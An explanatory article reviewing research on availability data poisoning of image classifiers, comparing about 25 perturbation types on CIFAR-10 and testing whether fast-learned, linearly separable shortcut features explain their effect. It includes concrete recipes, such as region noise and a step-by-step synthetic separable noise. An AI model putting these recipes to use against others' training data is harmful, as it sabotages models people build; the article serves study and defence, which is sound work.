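# Why some data poisons work better than others: shortcut features and the speed at which networks learn them

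## Poisoning a whole training set

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. In availability poisoning, the poisoner tries to make the model useless by lowering its accuracy on all clean data. Changes too faint for a person to notice can do this to an image classifier, even when every label is left as it was. Some poisons reduce a network that would have classified 95% of new images correctly to the level of guessing, while others, with changes just as large, barely affect it. One explanation is that the strongest poisons contain patterns that a network learns very quickly, before it has learned much about the pictures themselves.

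### How an image classifier trains

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a probability for each possible class. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them, which start at random values. At each training step, the trainer feeds in a small batch of labelled images, computes a loss that measures how badly the network's probabilities match the labels, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class, averaged over images. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of −ln(1/10), or about 2.3. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. One pass through all the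 training images is called an epoch, and a training run usually takes dozens of epochs.

Training accuracy is the share of training images that the network classifies correctly. Test accuracy is the same share for images it never trained on, and is what matters in use. High training accuracy is a good sign only if the training and test images come from the same source, and poisoning makes the sources differ.

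Most experiments on availability poisoning use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. The photographs are 32 by 32 pixels, and 50,000 of them are used for training. The usual network is ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network that is small by current standards. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, trained theirs for 100 epochs on batches of 128 images, which is fairly typical. On clean data, a ResNet-18 reaches a test accuracy of roughly 92% to 95%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

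### Who poisons, and what they can change

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies poisoning by its goal. Availability poisoning degrades a model's performance on all kinds of inputs. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output only on a few inputs the attacker has chosen. A backdoor leaves the model working normally unless an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image.

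Early availability attacks were hostile. NIST describes one against spam filters, in which the attacker's spam contained long runs of words from legitimate email, so that a filter trained on it began to reject real messages. In much of the recent work, the poisoner is the owner of the data. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a private company that collected more than three billion face images without consent to build commercial face recognition. An owner who expects this can alter photographs before posting them, so that a model trained on the scraped copies is worthless. Owners can intervene this way before release, whereas lawsuits over scraped images and the disclosure rules in the EU's AI Act address misuse after it happens, as *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out.

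*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gave such images their usual name. The technique is also called a "generalisation attack" or a "delusive attack". Some papers call the owner the defender and the scraper the attacker, and others do the opposite, so it is simpler to call whoever alters the data the poisoner and the network that trains on it the victim.

In a fairly standard setup, the poisoner adds a perturbation to each image and leaves the labels correct. The perturbation may shift any colour value by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-step scale that digital images use. Researchers generally treat shifts of this size as invisible. The poisoner doesn't know the victim's architecture, starting parameters or training recipe, and cannot revise the images after releasing them.

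The poisoner is usually allowed to perturb every image in the training set, which is a strong assumption. Huang and colleagues assume an owner who controls only part of the data, yet their main experiments perturb all of it. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, defend the assumption with the example of a social media company, which could process every photograph before publishing it. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) calls the requirement "hardly practical". Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, think that owners are unlikely to adopt these methods, partly for this reason and partly because a published image has to withstand every countermeasure invented later. These objections to protecting photographs this way seem right, but total control is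 convenient for studying why some poisons work better than others, because the victim's network learns only from poisoned images.

### The two-level problem

The poisoner's goal has a precise form. Let $x_i$ be the clean training images, $y_i$ their labels and $\delta_i$ the perturbations. Let $F(x;\theta)$ be the network with parameters $\theta$, $L$ the loss, $D$ the distribution of clean data, and $S$ the set of perturbations small enough to be allowed. The poisoner wants to solve

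$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(F(x;\theta(\delta)),\,y)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i).$$

In the lower line, the victim finds the parameters that best fit the perturbed images. The poisoner picks the perturbations that make those parameters do worst on clean images, as shown in the upper line.

This problem is hard because the perturbations affect the upper line only through $\theta(\delta)$, the result of an entire training run. To find out which way to nudge a single pixel, the poisoner has to work out how the nudge would have changed the finished network, which means tracing derivatives back through every update of the run. With 50,000 images, batches of 128 and 100 epochs, there are about 39,000 updates. This work yields one small improvement to the perturbations, after which the poisoner must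 train again from scratch. The poisoner can't solve the lower line exactly for deep networks, as one can for simpler models such as support vector machines, where a single well-chosen training example can then do serious damage.

One approximation traces back through only the last few updates, which takes less computation but gives biased answers. Another uses the implicit function theorem to get the derivative of the trained parameters from the curvature of the loss at the end of training, without the history. But the formula requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, and ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) approximates that matrix layer by layer, and its results are a good guide to how well direct attempts currently work. Its method produced a CIFAR-10 poison in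 3.8 hours that left a ResNet-18 with 42.33% test accuracy. A more conventional solver took 11.5 hours and left it with 78.23%. Huang and colleagues' method, which drops the upper line, took less than half an hour and left it with 32.71%.

So a method that doesn't optimize the poisoner's stated goal outperformed the methods that do. Better solvers may eliminate this difference, but for now the two-level problem is more useful for defining a successful poison than for making one.

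### Three ways round it

Most practical methods compute perturbations against a surrogate, a model that the poisoner trains in place of the unknown victim model. Surrogates vary widely. Neural tangent generalisation attacks, for example, use a mathematical description of a very wide network.

Huang and colleagues' poisons are error-minimising. They turn the poisoner's maximisation into a second minimisation:

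$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \min_{\delta_i} L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i).$$

The surrogate trains for a few steps on the perturbed images. The poisoner then shifts each colour value slightly in whichever direction lowers the surrogate's loss, and clips the total shift to 8/255. These two stages alternate until the surrogate makes almost no errors. On CIFAR-10, the resulting poison lowered a ResNet-18's test accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93%. Huang and colleagues reason that an image with almost no loss produces almost no gradient, so the network has nothing to learn from it. This explanation is incomplete, because the loss is low only for the surrogate, which was trained alongside these perturbations. A new victim network starts at a loss of about 2.3, like any other network, and has to learn to use the perturbations before they can lower its loss.

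To make error-maximising poisons, Fowl and colleagues train a surrogate on clean images, freeze it, and alter each image in 250 small steps that raise the surrogate's loss rather than lower it. The results are adversarial examples, which are usually used to make a trained classifier fail but here serve as training data under their original labels. Huang and colleagues had tried the same method with 20 steps and found that perturbing each image separately did not stop a network from learning. With 250 steps, Fowl and colleagues reduced test accuracy to 6.25%.

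That is worse than guessing, so the victim must have learned something systematically wrong. Fowl and colleagues propose that the attack adds faint cat features to, say, a picture of a dog that is still labeled "dog", and the victim learns that cat features mean dog. To test this, they relabeled each poisoned image as the class that the surrogate mistook it for, and test accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The victims also confused the same classes that the surrogate had confused under attack. These results seem to support the explanation well, at least for this family of poisons.

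Synthetic perturbations need no surrogate. Yu and colleagues scatter random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, give all the points near one corner the same label, and turn each point into a faint image pattern. Even a linear classifier can sort these patterns by class. Earlier methods took dozens of hours to compute perturbations for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, but this procedure takes seconds. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' 2022 experiments include two even simpler designs: a grid of randomly coloured squares, and smooth random patterns that contain only low frequencies. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) does use a surrogate, but only a plain linear classifier. It needs less than a minute of computation on a graphics processor, compared with over 15 hours for one robust variant of the error-minimising method, and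 the resulting poison lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%. If patterns this crude can match heavily optimised ones, the poisons probably don't owe their effect to the optimisation.

### One perturbation per class, or one per image

A class-wise poison adds the same perturbation to every image in a class, $x_i' = x_i + \delta_{y_i}$, so CIFAR-10 needs only ten perturbations. A sample-wise poison gives each image its own perturbation, $x_i' = x_i + \delta_i$, so CIFAR-10 needs 50,000.

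Huang and colleagues found that random noise has little effect on a network's training when it is drawn separately for each image. When they used one noise pattern for all the images in a class, the network stopped learning anything useful after about the fifteenth epoch. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 11.64% at the end of training on a poison of this sort. Per-image and per-class noise are equal in amount, but only per-class noise predicts the label. If every frog image has the same noise pattern, a network can lower its loss by learning to associate that pattern with "frog".

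Class-wise poisons take little compute to make, but they protect an owner poorly. As Yu and colleagues note, a scraper who obtains one original photograph can subtract it from the poisoned copy to find the perturbation, then remove that perturbation from every image that shares it. Sample-wise poisons avoid this, but they must still contain some feature that the victim network can use to identify an image's class, and it is less obvious what that feature is.

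### What "unlearnable" means

Networks fit poisoned training sets easily. Fowl and colleagues' ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.99% of its poisoned training images but only 6.16% of their clean originals. It had learned to classify images by their perturbations, so it had very little useful information once they were removed. Zhang and colleagues write that poisons built around such signals are meant "not to stop training from converging" but to make the network learn a rule that depends on something absent from clean images.

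Fowl and colleagues' error-maximising poison and class-wise error-minimising perturbations both ruin test accuracy, but only the latter seem to keep the network from learning about the real content of the pictures. In their 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues froze poisoned networks at various points in training and refitted only the last layer, using 5,000 clean images. A network with random, untrained layers reached 35.97% this way. Networks trained on the error-maximising poison reached 69.99%, so they had learned many useful features but were misusing them. This fits the cat-and-dog explanation, in which the perturbations are made of real features. With class-wise error-minimising perturbations, the best result was 34.09%, slightly worse than with untrained layers.

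### Equal size, unequal harm

Fowl and colleagues compared several poisons on CIFAR-10, all with the same limit of 8/255 and all against a newly initialised ResNet-18.

| Perturbation | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% |
| TensorClog, which aims to make the victim's gradients vanish | 84.24% |
| Gradient alignment, which steers the victim's updates towards a harmful goal | 53.67% |
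| DeepConfuse, which trains a perturbation generator against a surrogate | 31.10% |
| Error-minimising | 19.85% |
| Error-maximising, 250 steps | 6.25% |

The exact figures depend on who does the training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got a final test accuracy of 8.15% for their version of the error-maximising poison and 32.83% for the sample-wise error-minimising one, but the order reverses for peak test accuracy, the best score at any epoch. The spread remains whichever recipe is used, and it appears even within a single method. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found that, under the same limit on size, error-maximising perturbations from 10 steps left their network at 61.84%, against 8.15% for 250 steps. The size of a perturbation is therefore a poor predictor of the harm it will do.

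## Learning speed and effectiveness compared across 25 poisons

Most of the evidence that fast-learned poisons do more harm comes from one eight-page workshop paper by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2022). They trained the same kind of network on each of 25 poisons and recorded how soon it fitted the poisoned data and how well it classified clean images during training. Their result depends on how one measures harm, because a network's accuracy on clean images can rise substantially before it collapses.

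### Final and peak test accuracy

Let $A_t$ be a network's accuracy on clean test images after epoch $t$ of training on a poison. For a run of 100 epochs,

$$A_{\text{final}} = A_{100}, \qquad A_{\text{peak}} = \max_{1\le t\le 100} A_t .$$

Two class-wise noises from the 2022 study show how much a network's peak test accuracy can differ from its final accuracy. One noise divides the image into four large squares and shifts each square by a single random colour. The other gives every pixel its own random shift. ResNet-18s trained on them ended with nearly the same test accuracy, 11.45% for the squares and 11.64% for the per-pixel noise. But the first network never got above 24.51%, while the second reached 66.58% before it collapsed. The 250-step error-maximising poison from Fowl and colleagues behaves more like the per-pixel noise. It left the lowest final accuracy of all 25 poisons, 8.15%,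 but a victim who stopped training at epoch 8 would have had a network with 57.30% accuracy.

Across all 25 poisons, final and peak accuracy have a correlation of about 0.62, based on the published figures. Nearly all of this correlation comes from the five weak poisons that leave final accuracy above 60%. Among the 20 that push final accuracy below 50%, the correlation is about 0.07, so final accuracy barely predicts peak accuracy for the poisons that work.

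The difference matters because many practitioners avoid overfitting by saving the network after every epoch and keeping the version that scores best on held-out data. This early stopping protects them even if they don't know about poisoning. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore argue that peak accuracy is the better test of a poison. Peak accuracy slightly overstates how well the victim's network performs, because it uses the same test images to pick the best epoch and to score it, but this bias should be small with 10,000 test images.

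Early stopping reduces the damage, but a network that is right 57% of the time is still much worse than one trained on clean data. That might be enough for an owner who only wants to make scraped photographs not worth using.

### Early stopping needs clean images

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues say one advantage of early stopping is that the victim doesn't have to collect new data. That is true only if the victim already has clean, labelled images. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) consider a victim who scrapes a poisoned dataset and sets part of it aside for validation. The perturbations predict the labels equally well in the training and validation images. In their tests on five poisons, the network scored at least 99.98% on poisoned validation images and between 10% and 16% on clean ones. This victim would see no warning and have no reason to prefer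 an early epoch to a late one, so final accuracy is the more realistic measure in this case.

Choosing when to stop training is much easier with random label errors than with poisons. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), a validation set with the same kind of random label errors as the training data was good enough for this. At noise rates up to 0.4, the chosen epoch was only a few tenths of a percentage point worse than the best one. Random errors can't be predicted from the image, so a network that memorises them does worse on new examples, even mislabelled ones, whereas a network that learns a poison's perturbations does better on new poisoned examples. The same study tested Label Wave, which uses no held-out data and stops training when the fewest training images change their predicted class from one epoch to the next.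 It worked about as well at these noise rates, but it relies on the network learning the real pattern before memorising the errors, and a fast-learned poison probably reverses that order.

A victim who suspects poisoning could label a few hundred images by hand and measure the model's accuracy on them. With 500 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about two percentage points, which is easily small enough to distinguish 57% from 8%. This check is simple for images of frogs and trucks but harder for a face recognition company, which may have no photographs of a particular person except the ones that person has altered.

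### The 25 poisons

Each poison was an altered copy of the CIFAR-10 training set, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a new ResNet-18 on each one for 100 epochs. They used stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9, which carries most of the previous update into the next, and a weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.1 for the first 50 epochs and 0.01 for the rest.

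Nine of the poisons were error-maximising. Two were error-minimising, one class-wise and one sample-wise, both made with Huang and colleagues' code. The remaining 14 were random class-wise noises that needed no surrogate. Convolutional networks seem to favour features that are local or vary slowly across the image, so the researchers designed two families of noise to exploit this.

Region noise consists of flat patches of colour. To make a pattern with $n$ regions, the poisoner draws $n$ random colours, whose red, green and blue components are each either +8/255 or −8/255. The poisoner then tiles the 32 by 32 image with $n$ squares, one of each colour, that are $32/\sqrt{n}$ pixels on a side. (The two-region pattern is an exception because two squares can't tile the image.) Four regions give squares of 16 by 16 pixels. With 1,024 regions, every square is one pixel, and the result is the per-pixel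 noise described above.

Low-frequency noise is made with the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves, from slow changes across the whole picture to fine alternations between neighbouring pixels. For each colour channel, the poisoner fills the $n$ by $n$ block of strengths for the slowest waves with random Gaussian numbers, sets the rest to zero, and transforms the result back into an image. A 2 by 2 block gives smooth blotches, and an 8 by 8 block gives a busier texture.

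| Poison | Peak test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 region | 75.83% | 74.79% |
| 2 regions | 34.96% | 31.14% |
| 4 regions | 24.51% | 11.45% |
| 16 regions | 24.54% | 20.32% |
| 64 regions | 33.21% | 13.00% |
| 128 regions | 44.26% | 12.22% |
| 1,024 regions (per-pixel noise) | 66.58% | 11.64% |
| Low frequency, 2 by 2 | 53.51% | 45.36% |
| Low frequency, 3 by 3 | 43.36% | 42.71% |
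| Low frequency, 7 by 7 | 53.72% | 32.74% |
| Low frequency, 8 by 8 | 75.96% | 41.54% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 33.22% | 19.19% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 33.77% | 32.83% |

No poison in the study has a lower peak than four random coloured squares. The researchers admit that this region noise is slightly visible even at 8/255, which is a practical drawback. Low-frequency noise did worse than they had presumably hoped.

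### Speed and peak accuracy

To measure learning speed, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues noted the first epoch at which the training loss fell below 0.5:

$$T = \min\{\,t : L_t < 0.5\,\},$$

where $L_t$ is the average cross-entropy loss on the poisoned training images at epoch $t$. A loss of 0.5 means that the network typically gives the correct class a probability of about $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61, compared with 0.1 at the start. The researchers call the threshold arbitrary, and justify it by noting that nearly 85% of their poisons reached it by epoch 10.

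They plotted $T$ against peak accuracy and found that the poisons the network fitted sooner had lower peaks. One would expect this if the network stops learning about the pictures once the perturbations have lowered its loss. They conclude that a poisoner should try to lower the victim's loss early in training.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title, *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, suggests. The paper reports no correlation coefficient or repeated runs, and it doesn't list the crossing epochs. Because $T$ is a whole number of epochs, about 21 of the 25 poisons share at most ten possible values, so many of the poisons that matter most must be tied.

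Some of the correlation is also nearly guaranteed. The weakest poison in the study leaves final accuracy at 86.93%, so the network must be treating its images much like clean ones, which take a while to fit. Any poison this weak will show slow learning and high accuracy, close to the results on clean data. A poisoner needs to know whether learning speed also predicts the ranking among poisons that do serious damage, and the evidence from the two families of random noise is mixed.

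For low-frequency noise, the researchers report that the network learns more slowly and peak accuracy rises as the block grows from 2 by 2 to 8 by 8. This is roughly true from 3 by 3 upwards, with a large jump at 8 by 8. By this description, 2 by 2 noise should be learned fastest and have the lowest peak, but its peak is 53.51%, about the same as for 7 by 7.

Region noise may not fit the headline result. The researchers write that the network generally learns these poisons more quickly as the number of regions increases, with a "sweet spot" at 4 and 16. Peak accuracy, however, rises steadily beyond 16 regions. If the network really fits 128-region noise sooner than 4-region noise, then the faster poison has the higher peak, and the headline result fails for region noise. Alternatively, learning may speed up until about 16 regions and then slow down, in which case the result would hold. The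 paper shows loss curves for 1 to 128 regions but doesn't report when each one crossed 0.5, so we can't tell from the published numbers which is true. The network does seem to learn per-pixel noise slowly, given how long Huang and colleagues' network went on learning from the pictures despite it.

One-region noise fails for a simpler reason, which is that it has too few colours to give each class its own. Each class gets one flat colour with two options for each of its three components, so there are only $2^3 = 8$ possible colours for ten classes. Some classes have to share, and ten random draws produce only about six different colours on average. The network has to learn something about the pictures to tell apart classes that share a colour. Two regions allow 64 patterns, but the chance that at least two of the ten classes match is still slightly more than half. Four regions allow 4,096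 patterns, and the chance falls to about 1%. So the large improvement from one region to four is probably due in large part to how reliably the noise identifies the class, and it is weak evidence about speed itself.

Even a perfect correlation between learning speed and effectiveness would not show that speed is the cause, because the same property of a noise pattern could make it quick to learn and also hinder the learning of other features. Zhu and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing speed itself by training on the same poisons at different learning rates. At an initial rate of 0.0001, their ResNet-18 could not learn clean CIFAR-10 properly, but it still reached 100% training accuracy on the poisoned versions. The poisons also did less harm at this rate than at 0.01, with much higher peak accuracy on clean test images.

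I would expect this if timing matters, though smaller steps slow down learning about the pictures too. The result may also be partly an artefact of measuring accuracy only once per epoch, because at a high learning rate the network can pass its best point between measurements. A better test would change how quickly the network learns the perturbations without changing how quickly it learns about the pictures.

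### Stronger attacks and stronger poisons

Fowl and colleagues succeeded with 250 attack steps where Huang and colleagues had failed with 20, which suggested that stronger attacks make stronger poisons. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this with their nine error-maximising poisons. They counted an attack as stronger if it used more steps or transferred better, meaning its images also caused errors in networks it was not designed for. To measure transfer, they trained four networks of different designs on clean CIFAR-10 and averaged the share of each poison's images that these networks misclassified.

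Six of the nine attacks add a perturbation of at most 8/255, computed with either ordinary gradient steps or steps with momentum. The other three are functional attacks, which don't keep within the 8/255 limit. The simplest recolours the image, changing every pixel of a given colour to the same new colour. The other two also warp the image slightly, and one of them adds an ordinary perturbation as well.

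| Attack | Surrogate | Average transfer | Peak test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | ResNet-50 | 17.34% | 83.43% | 61.84% |
| 100 steps | ResNet-50 | 80.26% | 45.02% | 11.59% |
| 250 steps | ResNet-18 | 91.70% | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| 10 steps with momentum | ResNet-18 | 33.63% | 71.18% | 25.27% |
| 100 steps with momentum | ResNet-18 | 41.46% | 69.05% | 14.58% |
| 250 steps with momentum | ResNet-18 | 38.12% | 70.20% | 12.36% |
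| Recolouring | ResNet-18 | 59.64% | 87.09% | 86.93% |
| Recolouring and warping | ResNet-18 | 84.52% | 83.82% | 83.37% |
| Recolouring, warping and perturbation | ResNet-18 | 91.13% | 80.31% | 80.00% |

The combined functional attack causes already trained networks to misclassify 91% of images, but a new network trained on those images still reaches 80% accuracy. Trained networks misclassify only 12% of images with per-pixel noise, yet training a new network on them reduces it to near guessing. A change can fool a trained network just by pushing an image across a decision boundary, whereas a poison's changes must have something in common that a new network can use to predict the label. The functional attack's recolourings may not have this.

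The researchers also point out that peak accuracy was lower with 100 steps than with 250, at 45.02% against 57.30%. But the surrogate network also differed, a ResNet-50 for the 100-step poison and a ResNet-18 for the 250-step poison, so the gap may not come from the number of steps. Among the attacks with momentum, which all used a ResNet-18, the number of steps made almost no difference to peak accuracy, though more steps lowered final accuracy.

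Transfer looks like a good predictor if the functional attacks are left out. Among the six attacks that obey the 8/255 limit, the correlation between average transfer and peak accuracy is about −0.90, so the attacks that transferred better generally made better poisons. Six attacks is a small sample, but I think transfer is useful for comparing similar attacks and of little use for comparing attacks of different kinds.

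### Peak accuracy in later work

Zhu and colleagues provide the most useful check on the 2022 figures. They trained five architectures on nine poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, with four initial learning rates, and recorded the highest test accuracy across these schedules. Six of their poisons closely match poisons in the 2022 study. DenseNet-121 is a deeper convolutional network. ViT is a vision transformer, which has no convolutional layers of the usual kind. CIFAR-100 is a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

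| Peak test accuracy | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Zhu and colleagues, ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 regions | 24.51% | 32.06% | 34.15% | 30.13% | 13.17% |
| 16 regions | 24.54% | 35.81% | 44.67% | 31.00% | 20.37% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 33.22% | 49.03% | 48.37% | 63.42% | 32.98% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 33.77% | 40.80% | 47.81% | 56.64% | 34.66% |
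| Error-maximising | 57.30% | 62.03% | 68.28% | 64.21% | not tested |
| Per-pixel noise | 66.58% | 79.30% | 80.78% | 58.10% | 55.47% |

The peaks are higher than in 2022, as expected when the victim can choose among four learning rates. On a ResNet-18, the order is the same except that the two error-minimising poisons, which were half a point apart in 2022, swap places. Four-region noise has the lowest peak in every column. By final accuracy, class-wise error-minimising noise would have beaten four-region noise on CIFAR-100, leaving the ResNet-18 at 0.75% rather than 3.95%.

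Final accuracy also depends more on the victim's architecture. Per-pixel noise left the ResNet-18 at 11.02% but the DenseNet-121 at 80.63%. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, a later paper from the group behind the 2022 study, likewise reports that random class-wise noises vary in effectiveness across architectures, and that they stop working under strong data augmentation, such as blanking out part of each image or blending two images.

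Zhu and colleagues did not record when the loss fell below a threshold for each poison, so they repeat only half of the comparison. Measurements by Liu and colleagues can stand in for the other half. At each of the first ten epochs, they measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from a batch of poisoned images and the gradient from the clean originals. This similarity is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. While it is close to 1, training on the poison is nearly the same as training on clean data. For sample-wise error-minimising noise, the similarity fell below 0.5 after one epoch. The same drop took two epochs for neural tangent generalisation attacks, three for a version of error-minimising noise hardened against countermeasures, four for error-maximising noise, and five for autoregressive noise, in which a fixed rule generates each pixel's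 shift from its neighbours.

The peak accuracies that Zhu and colleagues found for these five poisons on a ResNet-18 are, in the same order, 40.80%, 45.01%, 41.53%, 62.03% and 65.70%. Except for the second and third, which are swapped, the poisons that diverged from clean training sooner had lower peaks. The comparison covers only five poisons, the two teams trained their networks differently, and the 0.5 threshold is just as arbitrary here. I still find it more persuasive than the original plot, because it uses a different measure of speed from a different laboratory and avoids the problem of weak poisons, since all five reduce final accuracy to about 25% or less.

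Few recent papers make such comparisons possible, because most still report a single accuracy at the end of training. Liu and colleagues evaluate every poison after 100 epochs. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) train for 200 epochs in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*. Neither paper reports peak accuracy. Researchers also disagree about what a good final accuracy would be. Liu and colleagues point out that some want it as close as possible to random guessing, while others want it as low as possible.

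Ye, Su and Qian (2025) object in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* to relying on accuracy curves at all, since a rise and fall in accuracy doesn't show what caused it. They instead traced the parameters of a small linear classifier during training. On poisoned data, the parameters first moved towards the best solution and then drifted away from it. This agrees with the high peaks and low final accuracies in the larger experiments, though a linear model with 12 inputs is much simpler than a ResNet-18.

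Peak accuracy understates what a victim can recover by refitting the last layer on clean images, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did in 2023. With per-pixel noise, their best result was 66.79%, almost exactly the peak accuracy from 2022, and it came from the first few epochs, before further training had corrupted the useful features. With the 250-step error-maximising poison, the features kept improving throughout training even as test accuracy collapsed, so refitting recovered well over the 57.30% available from early stopping. With four-region noise, refitting reached 48.09%, about twice the peak accuracy, although refitting on top of untrained layers already gives about 36%.

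## Shortcut features and linear separability

Networks may learn some perturbations quickly because the perturbations are simpler than anything in the pictures. The best-known version of this idea is that effective poisons contain linearly separable patterns, which a linear classifier can sort by class. Most poisons fit this description, but some separable perturbations do almost no harm, and one very effective poison has perturbations that a linear classifier sorts less accurately than it sorts ordinary photographs.

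### How a perturbation becomes a shortcut

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but not in clean test data. In the usual example, most cows in a training set stand on grass, so a classifier can lower its loss by learning that a green background means "cow". In an experiment that Yu and colleagues cite, classifiers failed to recognise cows when the grass was missing. The shape of a cow's body is a core feature because it predicts the label on a beach as well as in a field.

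Grass becomes a shortcut by accident, whereas a poisoner creates one deliberately. Suppose that $w$ is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, with one entry for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, and define a feature as the weighted sum $w\cdot x$. If the poisoner adds $\delta = \tfrac{8}{255}w$ to every frog, the feature becomes

$$w\cdot(x+\delta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta, \qquad w\cdot\delta = 3072\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 96.$$

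On a scale from 0 to 1, the colour values in these photographs have a standard deviation of about 0.25. Their contributions to $w\cdot x$ mostly cancel because the signs are random, so the sum typically varies by only about $0.25\times\sqrt{3072}$, or 14. The perturbation therefore raises every frog's score by about seven times the normal variation, although it changes no colour value by more than about 3%. Clean frogs lack the extra 96, so the feature is useless for recognising them.

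Swapping perturbations between images shows whether a network has learned such a feature. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, added each perturbation to a randomly chosen image and counted how often the network predicted the perturbation's label. A network trained on clean data did so 9.97% of the time, as expected from chance, compared with 48.97% for one trained on error-minimising noise. In similar tests by Liu and colleagues, the rate was 88.96% for neural tangent generalisation attacks and 94.10% for Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise, but only 17.71% for the version of error-minimising noise hardened against countermeasures. That poison's shortcut probably depends on how the perturbation combines with its own image, so not every effective perturbation works as a label by itself.

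### The linear separability hypothesis

A linear classifier gives each class $k$ a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and assigns a perturbation $\delta$ to the class with the highest score $w_k\cdot\delta+b_k$. The perturbations are linearly separable if some choice of weights and constants classifies all of them correctly.

Yu and colleagues tested this on perturbations from four existing methods. They flattened each perturbation into a vector, scaled it to unit length, and gave it the label of its image. They then trained a linear classifier and a two-layer network with 30 hidden units on these vectors, and measured how well each fitted the training data.

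| Training data | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| DeepConfuse | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Neural tangent generalisation attack | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Error-minimising | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Error-maximising | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Error-maximising, aimed at a chosen wrong class | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The number of inputs does not fully explain these scores. A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs can typically separate two groups of randomly labelled points only if there are no more than about 6,000 points in total, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Yu and colleagues also checked whether the separability came from the surrogates' ReLU activation function, which makes a network piecewise linear. When they replaced ReLU with the smooth function tanh, linear classifiers still fitted at least 92.7% of the new perturbations.

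The methods in the table all produce separable perturbations, even though their objectives are very different. But they also all make fairly strong poisons. Without weak poisons for comparison, the experiment can't show whether separability distinguishes effective poisons from ineffective ones.

### Building separable noise from scratch

Yu and colleagues therefore made separable perturbations directly, without a surrogate or any photographs. For CIFAR-10, the recipe goes as follows:

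1. For every image, draw 25 random numbers from a normal distribution. These are the coordinates of a point in a 25-dimensional space.
2. Multiply the points of each class by a random matrix, which stretches the class's cloud of points in its own directions.
3. Give each class a different corner of a 25-dimensional cube, and move its cloud there. If the cube is large enough compared with the clouds, a flat boundary can separate any two classes.
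4. Arrange each point's 25 numbers in a 5 by 5 grid, and copy each number into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. This gives a 40 by 40 pattern, which is then cropped to 32 by 32.
5. Scale the pattern down until its root-mean-square size is 6/255 per colour value, and add it to an image of the matching class.

The noise takes only seconds to make. It left a ResNet-18 with 13.54% test accuracy and a DenseNet-121 with 10.6%, though VGG-11, an older and plainer convolutional network, still reached 28.3%. Other laboratories found the noise somewhat weaker on a ResNet-18, with accuracies of about 24% and 26%. Yu and colleagues also tried it on a dataset of faces from 10,575 people, poisoning the photographs of only 50 of them. The model recognised those 50 people 13.6% of the time and the others more than 80% of the time.

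Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, found that this synthetic noise works regardless of which images it is added to. Swapping perturbations among images of the same class changed test accuracy only from 14.07% to 13.59%, whereas the same swap with sample-wise error-minimising noise raised it from 15.88% to 30.74%. Synthetic noise made for CIFAR-10 also worked on photographs of house numbers, where accuracy was 9.58%, compared with 27.59% for transferred error-minimising noise. Error-minimising perturbations are just as separable, so part of their effect must come from something other than separability, presumably their fit to particular images.

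### Separable noise that does little harm

Yu and colleagues concluded that linear separability is sufficient for a successful poison, but one of their experiments contradicts this. When they skipped the patch step and drew a separate number for every pixel, the perturbations were still linearly separable, yet test accuracy stayed high on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house-number dataset.

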